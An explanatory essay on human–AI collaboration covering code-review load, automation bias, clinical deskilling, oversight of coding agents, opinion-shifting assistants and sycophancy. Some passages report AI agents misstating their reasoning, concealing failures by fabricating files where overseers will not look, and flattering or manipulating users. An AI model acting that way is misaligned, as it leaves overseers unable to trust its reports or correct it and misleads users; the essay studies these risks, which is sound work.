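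A worker can avoid waiting for the machine by supervising several jobs at once. This raises her output, but only up to a limit, because each job still takes the same amount of her time. If a job that used to take ten hours now takes one hour of her time, she can finish at most eight in an eight-hour day. To get more done, her employer has to find more people or have them spend less time on each job.

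### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

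Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of AI's effect remains uncertain. The company also had newer code than many, paid for unlimited use and was enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may gain less.

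By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, yet output had only doubled. People still had to specify, test and review the work. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

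Much of the remaining human review was brief. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with a human comment rose by a factor of 3.1 × 21/39, or about 1.7, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Substantive human review seems to have grown only as fast as the number of people available to do it, as Amdahl's law would suggest. The company got past this limit by letting more code through without substantive human review.

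The shortcut caused no obvious problems. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss security holes and code that becomes difficult to maintain years later. The study also did not include a team of AI agents working without developers, so it shows augmentation but can't establish synergy.

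Public projects show a similar tendency. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person and an AI made a pull request jointly, people usually closed it without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted ones was 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. The review rate fell most clearly among "fleet operators", from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

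### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies are now trying to automate their own research, where a small human contribution could matter a lot. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

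In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. They measure how much of the work Claude leads, not whether people working with Claude outperform it working alone.

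Neither company's figure can be used directly in Amdahl's law, which requires the share of time that people spend. If someone steps in once during a six-hour task and spends five minutes on it, her time is 1.4 per cent of the total, which allows a speed-up of up to 72 times. If that one intervention takes an hour, the limit is 6 times. Research would run 1.35 times as fast if Claude's 26 per cent took no human time and everything else went at its old speed, but people still supervise that work, and AI presumably speeds up much of the rest.

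The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months suggests that the human share is shrinking quickly, even if the ratings are somewhat generous. OpenAI's figure shows that in mid-2026 a great deal of work that would otherwise count as automated still needed people.

### Why competition might remove the person

Licklider expected partnership to be temporary, and there is an economic reason to think he was right. The faster the machine becomes, the more speed a company loses by waiting for a person. In the example with a 10 per cent human share, the partnership finishes 6.9 times as fast as an unaided person. A rival that could automate that share as well would finish 20 times as fast, or 2.9 times as fast as the partnership. If the machine were 1,000 times as fast as a person, full automation would be about 100 times as fast as the partnership.

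Her time also costs money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 for each of the 44 pull requests. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, a careful half-hour review adds $50. The company should pay for it only if:

errors prevented per review × cost of each error > cost of the review

If a human review costs $50 and prevents a $1,000 error in one of every ten cases, it saves an average of $100 per case. If a better machine leaves the reviewer only one such error to catch in every hundred cases, the review saves an average of $10, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will stop paying for it.

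This argument assumes that the machine can do the person's part of the job about as well as the person can, which the evidence doesn't yet show for most jobs. It also assumes that the company pays for its own errors. If a mistake would cost the company $1,000 and its customers $100,000, the company may drop a review that would save them all more than it costs. Competition can therefore lead companies to remove people too soon.

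### Where a person may remain useful

In chess, the goal is fixed before the game starts, but Engelbart's architect found out what kind of building he wanted by changing the drawing and looking at the result. An AI can't outperform him at reaching his goal while he is still forming it. The better results for creative tasks in the meta-analysis are weak evidence for this explanation. But the architect may need to make only a few choices. A machine could prepare ten complete designs overnight for him to choose from, and he would still be in charge of the building while spending very little time on it.

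Unusual situations give people another role, as Licklider noted. Suppose 1,000 different things could go wrong with a job, each with a chance of one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Nearly one job in ten will then involve a rare problem, and the machine may have had little practice with any of these problems. A person helps only if she notices the problem and handles it better than the machine would. The simulated centaurs show how hard this is. The weaker player still had valuable moves to contribute, but no realistic manager could find enough of them. The person may also lose the necessary skill if she rarely does the work herself.

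Governments can also require human involvement. If the law rules out using AI alone, a company only has to compare people working with AI to people working without it, and on average those with AI do much better. If the rule applies to every competitor, no company loses business by obeying it, although companies in countries without the rule would keep their advantage in speed.

Such a rule may not ensure careful review. At the software company, about half of pull requests received a human approval with no comment, and that share stayed roughly the same while the total number of pull requests tripled. Such approvals could satisfy a law that requires only what Baum and Laux call a gate. A stricter law could require a minimum time for each decision, or require companies to test reviewers with deliberate errors, but it would make human review more expensive and give companies more reason to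 avoid it.

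## Can a person still check a machine they think with?

A rule that requires human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake. Close coupling can help her do this, since someone who takes part in the work knows what is going on and stays in practice, and so should notice errors that a bystander would miss. But if she lets the machine interpret the situation for her, she has less of a view of her own to compare with the machine's. A designer who brings a person closer to the machine to protect her skill may therefore make her judgment less independent.

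### What happens to people who only watch

The argument for keeping people involved comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers often automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include emergencies.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may perform like a novice when she has to take over. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

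She may not know what state the plant is in, either. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing what matters in a changing situation and understanding what it implies. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

Telling the operator to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators at some plants had to keep a log, but people can copy down figures without taking them in.

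Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" for operators if engineers had installed the computer because it decided better and faster than they did. Operators cannot repeat its calculations in time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and the engineers had already found the operators' judgement inadequate. To let operators follow the details, engineers would have to make the computer work more slowly or use less efficient methods.

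Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on specialist knowledge, until the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people's level of control affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a change from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route must work out where she is, and the result shows her whether she was right. If she only reads a recommendation, she can skip working out her position and checking it against the result.

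A person's involvement helps more at some stages of a task than at others. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions. But performance also suffered when person and machine generated the options jointly. Bainbridge described research in which people controlled a single process better by hand, yet did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Involvement may therefore do little for a person's awareness if she already has too much to do.

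### What independence is worth

Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them, or 50, wrong. If the person checking them never rejects a correct decision, then:

errors left = machine's errors × (1 − share the checker catches)

Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A checker who catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 10, or 1 per cent of all decisions. A less independent checker, whose judgement has come to follow the machine's output, catches only 20 per cent and leaves 40, or 4 per cent. To get back to 1 per cent with the second checker, developers would have to cut the machine's error rate to a quarter of what it was, from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

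A manager might not notice the difference, because the better checker approves 96 per cent of decisions and the worse one 99 per cent. Adding another checker may not help much. Two people who each independently catch 80 per cent of the errors would together miss only 2 of the 50, but two who have both learned to judge cases as the machine does may miss the same 40.

A theory of how tools become part of the mind helps explain this loss of independence. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the address is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, because he relies on the notebook constantly, can easily access its contents, and automatically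 endorses what he finds there. They mentioned a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, but were unsure whether it was necessary.

Otto's notebook works like a memory because he automatically endorses what he reads in it. If he stopped to verify every address, he would be using it as other people use a guidebook. In the same way, a person who checks a machine's answer has to withhold that endorsement, so she cannot treat the answer as her own thought while she examines it as a claim that might be false.

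A language model's answers generally fail the fourth condition as well. Otto wrote his entries himself after accepting them as true, but a model's answer may be new to the person reading it, and if she accepts it automatically, she has never judged whether it is true.

A person could still trust the machine at some times and check it at others. People rely on their memories all day but check a calendar before booking a flight, and Otto could ask a friend to go through his notebook once a month. Such checks work only if someone has a source of knowledge besides the notebook.

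### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

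The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

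Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid alone was correct on 88. Its users responded correctly to about 5.6 of the 12 events it got wrong, but incorrectly to about five of those it got right, so they were almost exactly as accurate as the aid. An employer who cared only about the total would want the aid, but one who mainly feared the rare event that the aid missed might prefer people without it.

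Students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directions, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Skitka tried several remedies with another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with each direction, and telling students they must verify made no difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew members also had multiplication problems to solve, so a person with no other work might have helped more. The participants were students with little at stake, but a related simulation with two-person crews of pilots also found automation bias.

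### Doctors without their aid

These experiments were too short to show whether experts lose a skill they have spent years learning. Better evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

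Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which colonoscopies to do with it, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń's team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results for 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

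HMP Global Learning Network reports that detection was still lower after exposure to AI when the analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex. But all the "before" patients came earlier than the "after" patients, so seasonal variation, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain the fall, according to the review. The decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but part of it may be regression to the mean, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will often do less well in the next three. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to prompts, and that habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

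The software can also find growths that doctors would have missed. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that doctors in a Danish trial found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients with AI and 46.6 per cent without it. If a hospital's detection rate rose by these 12.5 points with the software and fell by 6 points without it, the hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in at least a third of its procedures. The two studies had different patients, though, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the software's benefit.

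A doctor uses her unaided skill to notice what the software has missed, so losing that skill makes her a worse checker even while the software is on. The loss therefore matters even in a hospital that always has the software and might otherwise accept some decline in unaided skill.

Other studies suggest that people can learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results in the later work of doctors who had trained with AI, but it compared only six doctors. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal". These results are compatible with a loss of skill elsewhere, because a doctor who searches for herself gets immediate feedback when the software marks something she overlooked, while one who waits for the mark gets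 less practice at searching.

### Developers checking code they did not write

A doctor can check a mark on the screen by looking at the same patch of tissue, but a developer supervising a coding agent may have to understand a whole program. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

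The developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never chose to read an agent's recorded reasoning. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers had already divided the work into small pieces, which the agent finished quickly. The recorded reasoning was also unreliable. One developer said the agent misstated its own reasons about 10 per cent of the time and still sounded confident.

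Most of the checking came afterwards, when the developers felt distant from the code. One who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the program set it. Asking the agent to correct a mistake created more work, because it might change other code and the developer would have to review everything again. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how it behaved. For prototypes, some developers let the agent write code freely.

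To save time, several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code if the agent wrote both. Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders over £50, and the agent takes this to mean £50 or more. It may then write a test that expects free delivery at exactly £50, and the incorrect code will pass.

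Planning the work with an agent is a form of active participation. One developer would write the few crucial lines himself when the agent kept getting them wrong, and someone who has done that knows what to look for later. But if the agent proposed the plan and the developer checks the code only against that plan, he will miss any error in the plan itself. His judgement is then close to what Baum and Laux call hybrid, because it depends on how the machine framed the problem. The interviews don't show how many mistakes the developers caught, so they can't show whether planning with an agent helped or hindered checking overall.

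### Proposed remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on this research to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent must pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces more material than she can read, and its repeated requests for approval wear down her attention. She also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

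The position paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train later models on them. Suppose tired users approve 90 per cent of plans with a smooth, confident summary but only 70 per cent of equally good plans that list uncertainties. Training on those approvals would favour the smooth summaries and make the next version harder to check. The paper has no experiment of its own and presents the loop as a risk that still needs testing.

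Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction, which means making the person think at chosen moments. For example, she might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or state what evidence would change her mind. They cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that such measures reduced overreliance on AI, though people may like these systems less. Skitka's "Verify" message had no effect, perhaps because students could ignore it, unlike a requirement to write down an answer. Written judgements on 100 approvals would take more than three hours at two minutes each, so Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it and to group related actions for review.

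Regular practice without the machine is an older idea. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They cite a flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in which people took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and afterwards noticed more of the automation's failures.

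The Polish study gives a reason for caution about this remedy. Its doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, an average of 34 each in the three months after AI was introduced, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between assisted and unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on their unaided work, so that they find out what they missed.

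An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of threats into X-rays of baggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses errors could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. Planting errors would provide the catch rate that the interviews with developers lacked, but it takes many trials. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the employer planted.

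Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted and revealing each one afterwards. Reviewers may still object to the surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the data to judge workers' performance for other purposes.

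They also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approving the work, and to remove targets that reward volume, such as the software company's demand that its developers double their output. Other proposals include shorter sessions, enforced breaks and shared shifts. The evidence on fatigue and attention is fairly good, but much of it comes from aviation and other monitoring tasks. It does not show how well a person can supervise an agent that makes hundreds of decisions an hour.

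### Would the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while the user of an agent has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. People do adapt somewhat. The developers had learned to divide up tasks, and Skitka's students followed fewer wrong directions after training. But the training did not help the students notice events that the aid had failed to announce, and a person overseeing an agent has to notice omissions too.

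Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations would make checking easier but doubt that they would be enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation and a wrong one may mislead her. Bainbridge worried that an operator might learn less about the plant from a display that she can understand without effort, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

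Another objection is that AI may become reliable enough to make human checking unnecessary. This is a serious argument for ordinary mistakes. If a machine errs in 0.1 per cent of cases and its checker catches only a fifth of those errors, 0.08 per cent of cases end up wrong, compared with 1 per cent for today's hypothetical machine and its excellent checker. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such dependable agents, and that training on human approval won't produce them if the people approving have stopped checking.

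A low average error rate is also less reassuring if the agent can predict what its overseer will inspect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating files. A checker who inspects a random 80 per cent of an agent's work has an 80 per cent chance of examining any given fabrication. But if she always skips the same fifth, and the agent can predict which fifth and puts its fabrications there, she will examine none of them.

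One answer is to have one person use the machine and another check its work. The checker doesn't need to treat the machine's answers as her own thoughts, but if she never does the work herself, she loses the knowledge that comes from doing it, like the operator in Bainbridge's control room. The two could swap roles each week and do some of the work without the machine. That would cost more than having one person do both jobs, and two people who learned the work from the same machine might still miss the same mistakes.

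## Can the machine change what the person wants?

Someone who checks a machine's work compares it with what she wants. If working with the machine has changed what she wants, she will accept work she would once have rejected, even if she checks carefully. People who hope that coupling keeps goals human are assuming that this will rarely if ever happen.

### Starting with human values

The strongest case for that hope comes from plans to make people better at AI safety research. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "enhanced human labour" to mean work of a much higher quality than anyone can do today. It might come from whole brain emulation (copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer), biological treatments or brain–computer interfaces. In each case, Carlsmith expects the enhanced worker to inherit human motivations by default.

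Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that this would matter most if people are not clever enough to work out how to make a superintelligent AI safe. They could first build an AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts, but that plausibly requires some success at giving AI human-like values, which they may also be unable to do. An enhanced person might have those values from the start and do better research than any unaided expert. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about brain emulation, likewise suggests that people could be more confident that a copy of a human mind has good aims than that a language model does.

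Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement, though he fears it will take too long. He notes that an enhancement becomes much less useful if it warps a person's values too much, and that a brain emulation would have to keep its human motivations over time. AI might be easier to shape in some respects, because developers work so hard on its motivations.

Human values would not guarantee safety either. Capable AIs are often expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and Carlsmith thinks this reasoning applies about as strongly to human-like goals. People live comfortably together partly because no individual usually has the option of taking over. He adds that people may be fairly nice by default but are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down.

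niplav's objection that an enhanced overseer can't keep pace with an improving machine also applies to a person and an AI working as a pair. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argued that rapid progress in AI would turn human–AI cyborgs into "basically AI systems". Suppose the two contribute equally at first and the machine's contribution doubles every six months. After three years the machine contributes 64 times as much as the person, who supplies one part in 65. As with Ashby's choice of plumber, her small part could still determine the outcome, but only if it continues to express her own goals.

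An enhanced person starts with human motivations, but what she wants may change over a year of working with a machine. Experiments with ordinary writing software suggest that people's views can shift within minutes.

### Choosing what the person sees

A writing assistant that suggests the next few words makes some opinions easier to express than others. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether this also changes what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others, in two groups, saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media was good when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

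Independent judges then rated every sentence without relying on what the writers said they meant. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. Some writers were probably saving effort, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

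The writers' own opinions moved too. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 59th percentile of the unaided group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

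Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30 per cent said so when the suggestions opposed their own view, and only 10 per cent when the suggestions matched it. After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had thought before it. The answers differed between the groups by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation. If the assistants caused that difference, they changed people's memory of their old opinion as well as the opinion itself.

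The experiment shows that a strongly slanted assistant can shift opinions on a topic where many people have no firm view. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants have as large an effect. The survey came soon after the writing, so we don't know whether the shift lasts.

Later work extended the result to more divisive topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its slant. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

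According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, slanted suggestions in the follow-up moved opinions more than prepared arguments that people only read. One explanation is that people partly infer what they believe from what they have just said. If so, taking an active part in the work, which usually helps a person keep control of it, may also make her easier to influence than if she only read the result.

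A machine can also influence people by putting one view first. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four debated topics in which people saw search results with or without an AI summary. The attitudes, intentions and policy support of those who saw a summary moved towards its position. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one halfway down, though it had no greater effect on intentions or policy support.

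These studies measured opinions about public questions, and a person can change her mind about school tests without changing what she wants from life. But people use such opinions to decide what to work for, so someone who plans a campaign with an AI may end up working for a different cause if the AI repeatedly presents one set of reasons first.

### Learning what the person approves

An assistant can also adapt to its user in ways that change her. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training an assistant on their ratings encourages sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

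Sycophancy can change a person's goals even if the machine only tells her that she is right, because she may have been unsure what she wanted. Suppose that after a quarrel she feels some anger and some wish to apologise. A friend might ask what the other person would say, while a sycophantic assistant encourages the anger she expressed in her message. She may then settle on a goal that was only one of several she was considering.

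Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic models endorse people's behaviour more often than human judges of the same situations do, and that users still prefer and trust these models. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured intentions, which people do not always carry out.

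In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied use outside the laboratory by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three ways a conversation can leave a person less able to act on her own values, and illustrated them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs above a forest she cares about, or her action by drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

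People's real values seldom appear in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation created the potential for such distortion. They used Claude models to screen and rate the conversations. On a four-step scale, the models' ratings were within one step of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs.

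| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

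In a typical conversation about values, the user asked for a verdict on another person or on their own behaviour, and the assistant gave a confident one, such as calling a partner "toxic". Users rarely pushed back. The search for signs that anyone's value judgement had been distorted found none, but this is weak reassurance because the method relies on people recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A person whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about, and a person who regrets the change may not mention it.

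Distorted actions were easier to detect because people sometimes objected afterwards. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant had drafted, then told the assistant "it wasn't me" or said that they should have trusted their intuition. Such regret is imperfect evidence of distortion, because a person may also disown a message that did express what she wanted if the reply was hurtful.

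In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations, users also gave more thumbs-up ratings to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to rated conversations in general. Ratings were low when users showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward some of the conversations that misled people most successfully.

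Training on people's preferences does not necessarily make assistants more likely to disempower users. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, which developers train to score answers as people would, to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not greatly change the share that disempowered the user. On this test, the training signal therefore offered little protection against an assistant that already tended to take over people's judgements.

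### Aims that neither partner had

Some conversations in the Claude study led to goals that are hard to trace to either the user or the assistant. Users began with a suspicion, perhaps about a colleague or a technical fault, and asked whether they were imagining things. The assistant confirmed the suspicion, the users added to it, and over 30 to 50 exchanges or more it grew into an account of organised surveillance. A person who first wanted to know why her phone was misbehaving could end up planning to expose a conspiracy. Some users in these conversations ended relationships or prepared public announcements.

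A reader of *Cyborgism* had predicted this kind of failure, in which a cyborg acquires goals that neither part had at the start. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger more generally, sorting human–AI pairs by how capable the AI is, how much feedback control the person has, and how much the two exchange. In the loosest pairs, the machine is an instrument, and its use can grow only as far as the person can keep controlling it. In integrated hybrids, such as future brain–computer interfaces and close work with language models, the person and the machine share in perceiving and deciding. The paper calls this form "both the most scalable and the most fragile".

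The same fast exchange explains both properties, because it can speed up either the correction of a mistake or its growth. Suppose a mistaken belief shrinks by 20 per cent at each exchange if the person checks it against other evidence, and grows by 20 per cent if the machine just agrees with it. After ten exchanges, the mistake is 11 per cent of its original size if the person checks it, or 6.2 times its original size if the machine agrees. If tighter coupling fits 20 exchanges into the same time, those figures become about 1 per cent and 38 times.

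Solé and colleagues call the self-correcting pair regulated and the other dysregulated. They think a pair can become dysregulated even if the person is intelligent, for example because she is isolated or too attached to an AI that always encourages her. The Claude data fit this to some extent. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. But this is a correlation, and people who already felt persecuted may have been more likely to become attached.

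The claim about scale and fragility is otherwise a hypothesis. *Cognition spaces* places systems on a conceptual map by judgement and does not measure how often tightly coupled pairs fail. The map's most important axis is also unclear. The text describes it as the person's feedback control, but the diagram's caption calls it human cognitive complexity. These are different, because a very intelligent person may have little control.

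Solé and colleagues also suggest that human–AI pairs could become units of selection, as organisms are in evolution. The mix of pairs could then shift in a direction nobody chose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have a flattering assistant and 900 have a more critical one. If 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second keep using theirs each month, about 54 flattered users and 62 others will remain after a year. The flattering style will have risen from 10 to 47 per cent of active pairs, although no assistant has changed and no user has asked for more flattery. If developers then copy what the remaining users seem to like, the next assistants will start from this more flattering mix.

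Solé and colleagues note that in biology, separate units have merged into stable larger ones only where something aligned their incentives and suppressed conflict between them. They see no guarantee that this will happen with people and AI, and the result could instead be harmful dependence.

### When a device acts on the brain

All of these influences reach a person through words that she could in principle reject, whereas deep brain stimulation acts directly on the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that send regular electrical pulses there, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The device has no goals of its own, but a few patients have wanted different things while it was running.

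Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after treatment with deep brain stimulation and lost it when the stimulation stopped. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported a more troubling case. Stimulation relieved a Dutch patient's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that relieved the disease without causing mania. They switched the device off, which left him bedridden but able to decide for himself, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

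Researchers disagree about how much such cases show. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists wrote more and more about changes to patients' personality, identity and autonomy, but few first-hand studies supported their claims. Gilbert and his colleagues suspected a "bubble" in which authors cited one another's speculation. Doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than an uneventful one, so case reports cannot show how often the changes occur.

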